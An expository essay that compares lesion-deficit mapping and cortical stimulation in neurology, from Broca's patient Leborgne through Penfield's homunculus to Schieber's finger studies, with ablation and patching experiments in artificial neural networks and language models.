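# Lesion-deficit mapping in the brain and ablation in neural networks: what removing one part can and cannot show

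## Lesions, stimulation and ablation as evidence about function

Lesion-deficit mapping is a method in neurology for inferring which brain regions support an ability from the brain damage of people who have lost it. A lesion is damage to a region, or its surgical removal. A deficit is the loss or weakening of an ability afterwards, as measured by a stated test. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, use a similar method called ablation. They switch off part of a network by replacing its output with a fixed or uninformative value, then test what the network can no longer do. In both fields, researchers infer what a part did from what is lost without it, and this inference is less reliable when an ability depends on several parts together.

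### From a lost ability to a place in the brain

On 11 April 1861 a man named Leborgne arrived on the surgical ward of Bicêtre, a hospital near Paris, with a gangrenous infection of the right leg. The surgeon, Paul Broca, asked how the illness had begun. Leborgne answered "tan" twice, with a gesture of his left hand, and he gave the same answer to nearly everything. He had lost his speech at about thirty, but he understood almost everything people said to him. When Broca asked how long he had lived at Bicêtre, he opened his hand four times and then held up one finger, correctly indicating twenty-one years. For the first ten years the loss of speech had been his only symptom. Then his right arm weakened, and later his right leg.

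Leborgne died six days after he reached the ward. At the autopsy Broca found a cavity the size of a hen's egg in the left hemisphere, mostly in the frontal lobe, where the back half of one fold of the surface, the third frontal convolution, had disappeared. The tissue had softened slowly, and Broca reasoned that the softening had probably started in the third frontal convolution because it had lost the most substance. Speech had been the first thing Leborgne lost, so Broca attributed that loss to the early damage, and the later paralysis to the softening reaching deeper structures. He thought it "extremely probable" that the frontal lobes held the faculty of speech, but left open whether a single convolution did. He said it would count against his view if lesions in any lobe could abolish speech, because speech would then have no seat in the brain.

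The inference rests on a comparison. Let *N* stand for all the parts of a system and *v* for its score on some test. The deficit from removing part *i* is

*d*(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

and a large *d*(*i*) is evidence that *i* contributes to whatever the test measures. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, give the rule in nearly these terms: a brain element *i* contributes causally to a behaviour *X* if a lesion in *i* results in a deficit in *X*.

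In Leborgne's case, both sides of the before-and-after comparison are uncertain. Nobody had tested his speech before he lost it, so his earlier ability has to be assumed from how a Parisian craftsman would have talked. By the time he was examined, he had lost much more of his brain than one convolution. Broca himself noted that the insula, a region of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, was gone, but he kept the brain whole for a museum and so could not trace the damage inward. In *Paul Broca's historic cases*, Dronkers, Plaisant and colleagues (2007) scanned the preserved brain with MRI and found that the disease had also destroyed the whole length of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the frontal lobe with regions further back. Any of these losses, or some combination of them, could have taken away his speech.

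A reversible lesion gives a cleaner comparison. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2015) retells an experiment by Broca's colleague Ernest Auburtin on a man who had shot himself in the forehead. When Auburtin pressed a blade lightly against the exposed frontal lobe, the man stopped speaking in the middle of a word. His speech returned when the pressure stopped. Surgeons now do something similar with a weak electric current. A few seconds of current over the language areas can act as a temporary lesion and block speech, while the same current over the motor cortex can make a limb move. Stimulation can therefore imitate either the loss of a region or its activity, depending on where the electrode is placed.

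### What a neural network computes, and what ablation removes

An artificial neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Its smallest parts are neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and its outputs feed the next layer. Engineers don't set the weights by hand; a training procedure adjusts them in small steps over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The engineers therefore have no description of what each neuron does, which is why they experiment on the network.

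A language model is a network that predicts text. It first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each one. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps for every token. Each layer reads the current sum, calculates something from it and adds the result back in. The layers of a typical language model contain two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head scores the earlier tokens for relevance to the present one and brings over a mixture of information drawn mostly from the high scorers. In "Anna dropped the cup because she", a head working at "she" might fetch information from "Anna". A block of ordinary neurons then works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into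 a probability for every possible next token. If we ignore some rescaling along the way,

final sum = starting list + everything the heads added + everything the neuron blocks added

An ablation deletes or alters part of this sum. It also has indirect effects, because every later layer receives the changed sum as input.

| What the experimenter ablates | What changes |
|---|---|
| A connection | One weight becomes zero; the neurons at both ends keep their other connections |
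| A neuron | A fixed number replaces its output, whatever the input |
| An attention head | A fixed list replaces what the head adds, so it no longer carries information from other tokens |
| A layer | The layer adds nothing new, and the stream passes on as it arrived |
| A direction in the residual stream | The sum loses one weighted pattern that runs across many of its numbers |

A direction is a weighted pattern of activity across many units, and a subspace is a set of such patterns. Ablation usually replaces a part's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, and the choice can affect the result. An ablation is more controlled than a stroke because the experimenter can run the same network on the same input with and without the part, and the remaining weights do not change to compensate.

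A unit is whatever an experimenter removes as one piece: a neuron, an attention head, a connection or a brain region. A single-unit knockout removes one unit and leaves the rest in place, while a joint removal takes out two or more at once. The choice of unit is itself a guess about the system. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in this field, cites a study that ablated single neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL and took for granted that they were the right units. The guess matters even in tiny networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. When they silenced one neuron together with all eleven of its connections, the score barely changed. When they cut only that neuron's connection to itself, it did more harm than cutting any other connection in the network.

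### Needed, sufficient, specialised

People who observe a deficit after removing a part tend to conclude that the system needs the part for the task, that the part is sufficient for it, or that the part is specialised for it. The subtraction above directly tests only the first of these claims.

Even a claim that a brain region is needed applies to a particular test at a particular time. Rats that have lost their motor cortex still perform most of the skilled movements they learned before. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) had such rats cross a row of obstacles, and by many measures the rats did as well as intact animals. The deficit appeared when the obstacles unexpectedly gave way underfoot, so tests on the stable course alone would have suggested that the rats could do without motor cortex.

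Time matters as much in people. Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021), in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, studied 134 survivors of strokes in the left frontal lobe. Damage to the fibres just above the insula predicted who would still have trouble speaking more than three months later. The amount of damage to Broca's area, the back part of the convolution that Broca singled out, did not improve the prediction. The study does not cover the first weeks after a stroke, and its authors accept that healthy speakers use Broca's area. So a region may take part in an ability even if the brain can eventually manage without that region.

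To test whether parts of a network are sufficient for a behaviour, researchers can switch off everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) describes this test on a model trained on protein sequences. A more common procedure is activation patching, which copies a part's activity from one run of the network into another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when it alone is active, and offers patching as the test. But patching leaves the rest of the network running, so it shows only that the part can change the outcome when everything else is active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that other sets of components might change the outcome equally well, so a successful patch cannot establish that the patched part is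 *the* mechanism.

Neuroscientists cannot keep a brain region working with the rest of the brain switched off, so they stimulate the region instead. In an essay for The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, Grace Lindsay objects to concluding from stimulation that a region is sufficient for a behaviour. She argues that many conditions are jointly sufficient for a behaviour and that none is sufficient alone. For example, researchers have called a structure in the brainstem sufficient for a mouse's cries, but a mouse without lungs or vocal cords does not cry.

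Early research on the motor cortex showed that a region can be sufficient to produce movement without being necessary for it. The Scottish neurologist David Ferrier had evoked a wide range of movements by stimulating the cortex of many mammals. At a congress in London in August 1881, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz showed a dog that walked about and avoided obstacles despite large cortical lesions. Ferrier showed a monkey with a small lesion of the motor cortex on one side and a paralysed limb on the other. Ferrier won the debate, partly because Goltz's lesions turned out to be smaller than expected. But Lopes and colleagues point out that later work confirmed how much movement dogs, cats and rats keep after losing their cortex. Ferrier's stimulation experiments had shown that activity in the motor cortex can drive movement, but not that a dog needs the region to walk.

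Specialisation is even harder to establish. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which video games still started. Some transistors were essential to only one game. Each of these performed a simple operation with no special connection to any game, although lesion logic would class it as specialised for the game that needed it. Jonas and Kording called the result "grossly misleading".

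Neurologists usually look for specialisation by testing a second ability. Leborgne could not speak but could understand, and Broca took this as proof of a separate faculty of speech. One such contrast is weak evidence, because speaking may be harder than understanding and so suffer first from any damage. A double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs ability A and spares B while another impairs B and spares A, removes this explanation. The textbook example, used in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, contrasts patients with damage to Broca's area, who have trouble producing speech, with patients with damage to Wernicke's area, further back in the hemisphere, who have trouble understanding it. Even a double dissociation is not conclusive, because *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a body of work in which double dissociations appeared in artificial networks that had no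 separate components for the two abilities.

### Three meanings of "synergy"

The word "synergy" has at least three meanings in writing about brains and networks. A muscle synergy is a set of muscles activated together in a fixed pattern to produce a movement. Stimulating one point of the motor cortex for long enough can make several muscles contract in a complex, coordinated movement. One open question is whether the motor cortex controls such patterns or single muscles.

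Informational synergy is information about a target that is available only from several units together. Suppose two units switch on and off at random, and the target is "yes" whenever exactly one of them is on. An observer who sees only one unit can do no better than guess the target, but can always work it out after seeing both.

The third meaning concerns non-additive effects, for which "interaction" is the clearer word. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of two units together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an intact system scores 100 out of 100 on a test. If removing either of two units leaves the score unchanged but removing both lowers it to 0, the relation is backup, because either unit is enough for the function. If removing either one lowers the score to 0, the relation is joint necessity, because the function needs every unit in the group, and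 removing a second unit has no further effect. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each unit a single score despite such interactions by averaging its contribution over all the orders in which the units could be added to the system.

These meanings do not match in the way the everyday word suggests. Suppose a network reports the answer in the example of the two random units. It is always right while both units work, and ablating either one reduces it to guessing. Ablating the other as well makes it no worse. The units are informationally synergistic, but removing both does less damage than the two separate removals added together. The reverse pattern, in which removing both does far more damage than the single removals, is typical of units that duplicate each other.

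Leborgne had damage to several brain regions, and nobody could say which loss had taken away his speech. An experimenter who ablates a single attention head knows exactly what was removed, but if that head performs a function together with others, removing it alone may not show what the group does.

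## How stimulation and excision mapped the human motor cortex

The motor cortex is a strip of the brain's surface just in front of the central sulcus, the groove between the frontal and parietal lobes. In the 1870s neurologists began to argue about whether it controls muscles one at a time or only in groups. Those who relied on patients with lesions generally favoured groups, while those who relied on electrical stimulation generally favoured single muscles, or at least small pieces of movement. Surgeons also removed parts of the region, but the resulting deficits did not settle the question.

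### Jackson's thirty muscles

The idea that the cortex represents movements came from John Hughlings Jackson, a neurologist in London. He watched how seizures travelled through his patients' bodies, examined brains after death, and concluded that particular parts of the brain coordinate movements. In 1873 he wrote that nervous centres represent "very complex movements" rather than muscles.

Jackson's best-known illustration is the hand. He supposed that it has thirty muscles, which the nervous centres represent in "thousands of different combinations". Each combination is a movement, much as a few notes can make many chords and tunes. Even if each muscle could only be on or off, thirty muscles would allow over a billion combinations. In the same passage he wrote that the central nervous system "knows nothing of muscles", and this became a slogan. In *Laying the Ghost of 'Muscles Versus Movements'*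 (1975), the Oxford physiologist Charles Phillips complains that people who repeated it usually dropped Jackson's opening words, "to speak figuratively".

In *Muscles or Movements?*, a history of the dispute, Zina Ward recounts a smaller example of Jackson's, in which a centre that serves three muscles might represent seven movements. All three muscles take part in every movement, but in different ways. In one, the first muscle flexes, the second holds steady and the third extends; in another, the first two flex and then the third extends.

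If a lesion destroys two of the seven movements, every muscle still contracts in the other five. A doctor who tests the muscles one by one therefore finds nothing wrong, though a test of the movements would reveal the deficit. Jackson used this distinction between muscles and movements to explain how his patients could lose some movements of a region "without obvious disability in that region".

Charles Beevor, another neurologist who held Jackson's view, described patients whose muscles failed in one movement but worked in another. Such a patient might be able to turn the trunk one way but not the other, although both turns use many of the same muscles. Francis Walshe, a follower of Jackson in the 1940s, argued that if the cortex represented muscles directly, a lesion that paralysed a muscle in one movement would paralyse it in all of them.

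This partial paralysis is the main evidence from lesions that the cortex controls muscles in groups. The argument depends on the lesion having struck the area that represents the muscles. If the motor cortex instead controls muscles individually and another area chooses which ones to use, damage to that other area could produce the same partial paralysis.

### Twitches, movements and fractions of movements

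In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig, two physicians in Berlin, applied a direct current to the exposed cortex of dogs and saw muscles twitch. Earlier experimenters had failed to get any response from the cortex. David Ferrier, who later won the London debate against Goltz, soon stimulated the cortex with an alternating current and saw complex movements rather than twitches. He thought they looked purposeful, and Jackson, who had watched him produce them in a monkey, agreed that they resembled the movements of a healthy animal.

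Ferrier thought that the motor centres for the arm, leg and face were as separate as the limbs themselves, but Jackson thought that each patch of cortex mainly represented one body part and also represented others more weakly. Jackson used this to explain seizures that begin in the forearm and then spread to the face and leg. He proposed that as the discharge within one patch grows stronger, it activates the weaker representations too. He admitted that he could not rule out that the discharge instead spreads from one centre to the next. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington supplied firmer evidence of overlap. After a small lesion confined to the arm area, he found degenerating nerve fibres in the lumbar spinal cord, which serves the legs.

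In 1917 Sherrington and Albert Leyton published a large study of chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas. They applied just enough current to the cortex to produce a visible movement. Each movement was coordinated but only a fraction of any useful act. Leyton and Sherrington therefore called the motor cortex a "synthetic organ", which builds actions by combining these fractions. The fractions were more distinct in apes than in monkeys, and more distinct in monkeys than in cats and dogs. When they applied the current for longer, they got sequences of movement that mostly seemed to have a purpose.

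But a coordinated movement need not get its coordination from the cortex. Sherrington and his colleague Hering had tested this earlier on lightly anaesthetised monkeys. When they stimulated the cortical point for straightening the elbow, the triceps contracted and the biceps relaxed. When they removed the cortex and stimulated the fibres leading down from it, the two muscles behaved the same way, so the cortex was not needed to coordinate them. Sherrington also found that stimulating the skin or a sensory nerve produced movements much like those he got from the cortex. Phillips concludes that the spinal cord supplies the coordination in both cases. Nineteenth-century critics had already objected that, on such evidence, one might as well say that the skin represents movements.

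### Penfield's procedure and his data

Robert Bartholow was the first to stimulate a human cortex. In 1874 he inserted electrodes into the exposed brain of a cancer patient and made muscles on the opposite side of the body contract. By 1909 the American surgeon Harvey Cushing was stimulating awake patients, and in 1926 Otfrid Foerster, a German neurologist who also operated, published a map of the human cortex. Wilder Penfield trained with both men. In the late 1920s he began to operate on people with severe focal epilepsy, in which seizures start from one place in the brain. He wanted to remove that place and do as little other harm as he could. He worked as follows:

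1. The patient stayed awake under local anaesthetic and could report sensations as well as movements.
2. Penfield opened the skull and touched the surface of the brain with an electrode, starting with a current too weak to have any effect.
3. He raised the current until part of the body moved or the patient felt something, and he recorded the result in notes, drawings and photographs.
4. From the responses he worked out where the seizures began and how much tissue he could remove without disabling the patient. Then he cut it out.
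5. His colleague Edwin Boldrey later copied the points from all the operations onto a common outline of the brain, by eye. The two men left out points they distrusted, for example because they could not get the same response twice or because a tumour had pushed the brain out of place.

Penfield applied current in pulses, 50 to 60 a second, for one to four seconds at a time. Surgeons still treat this as the standard technique, according to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation* (Aaronson, Martinez Del Campo and colleagues, 2021).

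In 1937, Penfield and Boldrey published results from 126 patients whom Penfield had operated on between 1928 and 1936. Boldrey condensed the results into 170 summary maps of the points that produced a response in each part of the body. Marco Catani reanalysed the data in *A little man of some importance* (2017). When the fingers moved, usually they all moved together, or two that normally cooperate did, such as the thumb and index finger. Some single points produced a grimace on both sides of the face or a vocal sound, both of which need several muscles.

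Penfield and Boldrey called the movements they evoked "crude". Roux, Niare and colleagues likewise evoked only basic, stereotyped movements when they stimulated the motor cortex of 100 patients who had no damage there (*Functional architecture of the motor homunculus detected by electrostimulation*, 2020). In some patients, they found several separate sites for the same muscle or movement.

Penfield's observation that fingers moved in groups comes closer to Jackson's doctrine than his other observations do, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A current that lasts for seconds has time to spread to neighbouring cortex and to centres below the cortex, and the spinal cord can group muscles by itself. The fingers might therefore have moved together even if the cortex beneath the electrode had a separate output for each one.

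### What the homunculus drawing left out

Penfield and Boldrey summed up their maps in a drawing of a distorted human figure laid out along the cortex, the homunculus or "little man". The size of each body part shows the amount of cortex devoted to it, so the figure has a large mouth and long fingers. In the maps themselves, the areas for different body parts are much less neatly separated than the drawing suggests.

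Above all, the drawing omits the overlap between sites. When Catani laid the maps of evoked sensations on top of one another, some places near the central sulcus belonged to four or more body parts. Some overlaps are expected, such as tongue with mouth, but others combine the mouth, arm and hand. Pooling many patients on one outline inevitably blurs the boundaries, but surgeons also see such overlaps in single patients, so pooling cannot explain all of them. Surgeons also often find that stimulating widely separated points moves the same body part, sometimes with a point for a different part in between.

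The sulcus also divides movement from sensation less neatly than the drawing implies. Neuroscience News' *Researchers discover the origin and evolution of a famous concept* reports that researchers who measured the published points found that, on average, 31% of the motor area lay behind the sulcus and 29% of the sensory area lay in front of it.

The proportions of the figure are also misleading. Penfield and Boldrey scaled it by the length of each area along the sulcus, but textbooks later presented the proportions as surface area. A figure drawn by surface area would have a much larger arm, closer in size to the hand and fingers. The maps also don't show the strength of the current, the number of patients who contributed to each area or the number of times Penfield stimulated each patient. The text of the 1937 paper gives 21 motor points for the mouth and lips, but one illustration shows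 64 and another shows more than a hundred.

Penfield knew the figure was a simplification. He published a better-proportioned one with Theodore Rasmussen in 1950, and warned readers not to attach too much significance to its shape and comparative size. Walshe criticized the homunculi more harshly at a symposium in London, where he called them descendants of Lewis Carroll's Jabberwock with Penfield in the audience.

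### The electrode as a temporary lesion

Penfield also reported in 1958 that while he stimulated the hand area, the patient could not direct the hand but could still move the foot and face at will. Sometimes the current produced no movement, and this loss of control was its only effect. Penfield thought that when the hand did move, it was because impulses had travelled from the cortex to lower centres.

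Stimulating a patch of cortex can therefore cause a movement and a deficit at the same time. Phillips gives a likely reason. To produce a voluntary movement, the neurons in the patch would have to fire in an organised pattern, but the current makes them fire in abnormal unison. This drives the outgoing fibres and prevents the patient from using the patch. If so, the movement the surgeon sees is a poor sample of what the patch normally does.

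Surgeons now use both effects. A "positive" response is a contraction in a patient at rest. To find a "negative" response, the surgeon asks the patient to repeat an action and watches for it to stop. Aaronson and colleagues explain that researchers disagree about why it stops. The current may disrupt a circuit that the action needs, or it may activate a circuit that normally inhibits movement. The stop resembles the effect of a lesion only in the first case. In one study, a weak current stopped movement at certain sites, and a stronger current at the same sites made muscles contract. The stronger current may have reached more distant neurons. Aaronson and colleagues quote a description of what a surgeon stimulates near the electrode: "an unknown number and unknown kinds of cells at unknown locations."

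### What patients lost after excisions

Excision removes tissue permanently, so the surgeon can test the patient for years afterwards, but the rest of the brain can adapt during that time. *Abnormalities of Motor Behavior After Cortical Lesions in Humans* reproduces Foerster's pictures of a patient who had lost the whole field for the arm and fingers in the left motor cortex. At first the right arm was completely paralysed. After two years of intense physiotherapy, the patient could use the arm again, bend the fingers together, and use the thumb and forefinger together, but could not move any finger individually. The left pyramid, the bundle that carries fibres from the motor cortex down through the brainstem, had degenerated completely, so the recovered movements cannot have depended on it.

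Other excisions left paralysis, as in a case Ludwig Guttmann describes in *Spinal Cord Injuries*. Guttmann was present when Foerster stimulated the cortex of a patient with focal epilepsy. Foerster cut out the areas for the foot, leg and abdomen, and the patient's right leg became paralysed and spastic, with stiff muscles. Penfield stressed recovery, reporting in 1954 that adults who had lost part of the motor cortex regained some coarse movement of the affected body part over time, which he compared to an infant's movements. Leyton and Sherrington had documented extensive recovery in their apes too.

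Foerster's patient is evidence against the idea that the special job of the motor cortex is to group muscles. Bending the fingers together and using the thumb with the forefinger are muscle synergies, and they are much the same movements that Penfield's electrode most often produced. The patient could still make both movements after losing the cortex that seemed to control them. The lasting deficit was in moving one finger without the others. This suggests that the cortex was needed more to separate the fingers than to combine them, but one case is not enough to settle the question, and two years of training may have built up substitutes that a healthy person never uses.

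Jackson based the claim that the motor cortex works with groups of muscles on his patients' lesions and seizures. The other evidence for it comes from Penfield and Boldrey, who saw fingers move together when they stimulated the cortex. The excisions by Foerster and Penfield were followed by paralysis, partial recovery and a lasting loss of skill, none of which is evidence that the cortex stores groups. Penfield himself did not believe that it does. He concluded that skilled movements had no "true representation" in the motor cortex, which he regarded as a "way-station" for commands from a hypothetical integrating system in the brainstem.

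Walshe drew the opposite conclusion from recovery. He argued that if the cortex were a keyboard with one key for each muscle or fragment of movement, removing a key would permanently abolish the corresponding movement. Jackson had already suggested that patients recover partially because the surviving cortex represents similar movements, which serve "next as well" as the lost ones. Penfield thought the brainstem took over after an excision, while Jackson thought neighbouring cortex did, and partial recovery fits either account. To choose between them, an experimenter would have to remove the suspected substitute too and see whether the recovered movement disappeared. Penfield faced a related problem years later, when he and the psychologist Brenda Milner studied patients who had lost their memory after surgery on one side of the brain.

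### Muscles or movements

By the middle of the twentieth century, there were two settled positions on how the motor cortex represents movement. Liddell and Phillips (1951), in *Overlapping areas in the motor cortex of the baboon*, pointed out that early experimenters had found distinct spots for many movements with electrodes, while Jackson and Walshe had inferred widely overlapping fields from their patients. The American physiologist John Fulton held that the smallest response to stimulation was the contraction of one muscle or part of one, whereas Walshe held that it was an organized pattern in which some muscles contract while their opponents relax.

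Walshe's side had a good argument about method. Physiologists used the weakest current that had any effect, waited several minutes between trials and dried the surface of the cortex. These precautions kept the responses small, so the experimenters would have seen isolated twitches even if the cortex represented whole movements. Walshe's side also pointed to Sherrington's finding that a single point can be unstable. Unlike a piano key, a point stimulated repeatedly may produce a stronger movement, the opposite movement or a different one. Sherrington had given this instability less weight. When he and Thomas Graham Brown reported it in 1912, decades before Walshe used it as an argument, they wrote that a rested point usually gave about the same result each time.

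In the 1940s both sides ran experiments to suit their own view. Ernst Gellhorn and his colleague Murphy stimulated rabbits, cats and monkeys with strong currents for ten seconds and saw complex, purposeful movements. The movements still occurred after they cut around the stimulated patch, so the current had not simply spread through the neighbouring cortex, but it could still have activated centres below the cortex.

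In 1947, Hsiang-Tung Chang, Theodore Ruch and Arthur Ward at Yale set out to map the leg area as finely as they could. They stimulated it with weak current, one millimetre at a time, and recorded the tension in eight muscles that cross a monkey's ankle. At some points only one muscle contracted, which Fulton's side took as proof of their view, but usually several contracted together in varying proportions. Each muscle had one point where it responded best, surrounded by a fringe that overlapped with those of other muscles. Chang, Ruch and Ward concluded that the arrangement was "midway" between a strict mosaic and a diffuse one.

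Phillips points out that they did not really test Walshe's claim. To show that a response involved only one muscle, they would have had to check that the opposing muscle did not relax. A muscle that is already slack cannot visibly relax, so the eight muscles would have needed some tension at the start.

In 1967 Hiroshi Asanuma and his colleague Sakata began stimulating the cortex through fine electrodes pushed into it. By Asanuma's calculation, a current of ten microamps directly excited only the neurons within 0.09 millimetres. He found small zones for particular muscles, and in 1973 concluded that the motor cortex "thinks in terms of muscles", a phrase he put in inverted commas. Phillips admired the experiments but doubted that the outputs came from such small areas. Repeated pulses also excite neurons indirectly, through their connections, from as far as half a millimetre away. When Phillips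 and his colleagues mapped the cortical zones for three hand muscles in baboons, each zone was at least six millimetres long, and the zones overlapped extensively.

Phillips then asked what a perfect experiment would prove. In this experiment, a physiologist records from every muscle in a monkey's limb, can detect relaxation as easily as contraction, and uses the weakest current that works. If only one muscle contracted, Jackson's theory could still be true, because the weakest current might reach only the leading output of that patch, and the waking brain could still combine such outputs in thousands of ways. If an organised group of muscles responded, Fulton's theory could still be true, because the patches for single muscles might be too small to stimulate separately. If muscles that work together had neighbouring patches, the current would activate a useful group by accident.

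Phillips thought the dispute over muscles and movements confused structure with function. An electrode can help trace which neurons connect to which muscles, but knowing the connections is not enough to tell how an animal uses them when it moves. Phillips wanted physiologists to work out the connections first. He also thought Jackson had never treated muscles and movements as opposing alternatives.

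Ward disagrees with him about Jackson, who had written that saying the cortex represents muscles directly was as misleading as saying that language is made up of letters. She attributes the deadlock instead to the different rules the two sides used to draw conclusions from observations they mostly agreed on. The physiologists concluded that the cortex represented a part separately if a current could move that part separately. The neurologists concluded that the damaged cortex had represented a movement if a lesion abolished the movement but spared the muscles. Neither side accepted the other's rule, so more data of either kind could not resolve the disagreement.

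A 1986 review, *Representation of movements and muscles within the primate precentral motor cortex*, said that newer findings "appear to resolve" the controversy. Ward thinks the controversy continues in different terms, with researchers now arguing about whether the motor cortex represents forces and muscle activity or the form and timing of movements. Later experimenters returned to both old methods in monkeys. Marc Schieber temporarily inactivated small patches of the hand area, and Michael Graziano kept the stimulating current on for longer.

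## What later studies found about fingers, muscles and small lesions

If each finger had its own patch of motor cortex, a small enough lesion would weaken only one finger. Surgeons had little chance to test this, because they cut out whole areas to stop seizures. In the 1990s Marc Schieber began to test it by using a drug in monkeys and by studying people who had had small strokes. He found no deficit limited to one finger, and the connections between cortex and muscles help to explain why. However, a few patients and some results from stimulation suggest that fingers do have separate patches.

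### Switching off part of a monkey's hand area

The drug muscimol quickly silences neurons and then wears off, which leaves the rest of the brain little time to adapt. Schieber and Poliakov (1998), in *Partial inactivation of the primary motor cortex hand area*, injected it at single points in the hand area of monkeys that had learned to bend or straighten one finger at a time, or the wrist, when they saw a cue.

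A large lesion of the motor cortex makes movements weak and slow, and the fingers lose their ability to move independently, as they did in Foerster's patient. If the hand area were an orderly map like the homunculus, a small injection should cause all of these problems in one or two adjacent fingers. If the whole hand area helped to control every finger, the injection site would not predict which fingers were affected, and a finger might become weak without losing its ability to move independently.

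The results fitted the second account. Schieber and Poliakov found little if any relation between where they injected along the central sulcus and which fingers were impaired. Sometimes a finger moved normally while the fingers on both sides of it did not. A finger could also bend normally but straighten poorly, or the reverse. Weakness and slowness could occur separately from the loss of independent finger movement.

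Muscimol spreads through tissue, which could hide a fine map, but this spread would not explain a spared finger between two impaired ones. If the map were orderly, a larger injection would impair a longer row of adjacent fingers without skipping any.

### Small strokes in the human hand area

Schieber (1999), in *Somatotopic gradients in the distributed organization of the human primary motor cortex*, analysed nine patients whose strokes had weakened the hand and little else. In five of them, all the fingers were equally weak. In the other four, weakness differed between the thumb side and the little-finger side. No patient had lost the use of only one finger, and the index, middle or ring finger was never the weakest. Schieber concluded that control of each finger is spread widely across the hand area, with a slight gradient. The part nearer the side of the head contributes somewhat more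 to control of the thumb side, and the part nearer the midline contributes more to the little-finger side.

The order of the motor map is easier to see between body parts than between fingers. When researchers compared stroke damage with maps of the motor cortex, the hand and shoulder maps overlapped by 63% and damage to either had similar effects, while the hand and face maps overlapped by only 10% and damage to each had different effects. Patients who had lost more than 37% of the hand map had no hand function.

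In 2004 a stroke patient in Tokyo was an exception to Schieber's pattern. Kobayashi, Sonoo and Shimizu, in *Pure motor stroke with major involvement of the index finger*, describe a 71-year-old man who had trouble with his toothbrush one morning. He scored just under 2 for straightening his right index finger or moving it sideways, on a scale where 5 is normal strength. He could bend the finger almost normally. His thumb was fully strong, and his middle finger scored 3 or 4. A scan showed two small strokes, one in the white matter and one in the precentral knob, a bulge in the cortex that marks the hand area. He had largely recovered two weeks later.

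Schieber had written that he knew of no patient in whom one finger was more than one point weaker than the other four. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that a small area is mainly responsible for the index finger, and even for one direction of its movement. But Schieber and Poliakov had also seen monkeys lose one direction of movement and keep the other, which they took as evidence of distributed control. If the cells for different fingers are intermingled, a small stroke will occasionally weaken one finger much more than the rest by chance, and doctors are more likely to publish such a case than an ordinary weak hand. The Tokyo patient is therefore a clear exception to Schieber's generalisation but weaker evidence against his theory.

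*Precise finger somatotopy revealed by focal motor cortex injury* (Ahdab and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient who had two strokes. The first largely spared the motor cortex, and mapping afterwards showed that the areas for different hand muscles overlapped. The second damaged the outer part of the hand knob and weakened only some fingers. Evidently, a lesion can weaken some fingers more than others even when the mapped areas overlap.

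### One neuron, several muscles

Every muscle has a pool of motoneurons, the neurons in the spinal cord that make it contract. In monkeys and humans, some neurons in the motor cortex connect directly to these pools. To find out which muscles such a neuron reaches, experimenters record its impulses together with the electrical activity of several muscles. They then take the few milliseconds of muscle activity that follow each impulse and average them across thousands of impulses. If a muscle's average activity consistently rises after the impulse, the neuron excites that muscle.

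Xu, Mawase and Schieber (2024), in *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control*, collect results on how many muscles each neuron affects. Experimenters who sampled five muscles in monkeys found that each neuron affected 1.4 of them on average. The average was 2.0 when they sampled ten muscles, and about three in another experiment with more than twenty. This branching from one neuron to several muscles is called divergence. The average rises as experimenters record more muscles, so the lower counts probably missed some connections. Some neurons reach muscles that act on all five digits, and others reach both the hand and the shoulder.

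In the opposite arrangement, called convergence, many places in the cortex drive one muscle. *On the functional organization and operational principles of the motor cortex* describes an experiment in which Rathelot and Strick injected rabies virus into single finger muscles of macaques. The virus, which travels backwards from neuron to neuron, reached cortical cells across the full width of the arm area, including the part that represents the shoulder.

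Cheney, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Distribution of Cortical Output Zones Affecting Combinations of Forelimb Muscles*, measured both arrangements in the same monkeys. While a monkey held its wrist against a load, they stimulated the cortex with single weak pulses, spaced far enough apart in time that their effects didn't build up, and averaged the activity of 12 wrist and finger muscles after each pulse. Neighbouring points affected the same combination of muscles across about a millimetre of cortex, beyond which the combination changed. The sites that affected any one muscle covered about 5 by 4 millimetres.

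Suppose a muscle's input comes evenly from its whole territory of 20 square millimetres. A lesion that destroys a square zone 0.8 millimetres across removes about 3% of that input, along with a little of the input to every other muscle whose territory overlaps there. The muscle might show no weakness. A lesion big enough to cut off all its input would also reduce the input to many other muscles.

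Cheney and colleagues call the motor cortex a mosaic of sites that represent muscles in different combinations. In one monkey, the neurons they recorded had 26 different sets of target muscles, and 21 of these sets appeared in only one electrode track. This finding is close to Jackson's idea that nervous centres represent muscles in thousands of combinations.

However, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar wiring. *Different contributions of primary motor cortex, reticular formation, and spinal cord* compares two earlier experiments. In one, a cortical neuron excited 27% of the recorded muscles on average, and the experimenters thought such selective connections could help the fingers move independently. In the other, a spinal neuron excited 20%, and the experimenters thought such connections could help form "functional units" for hand movements.

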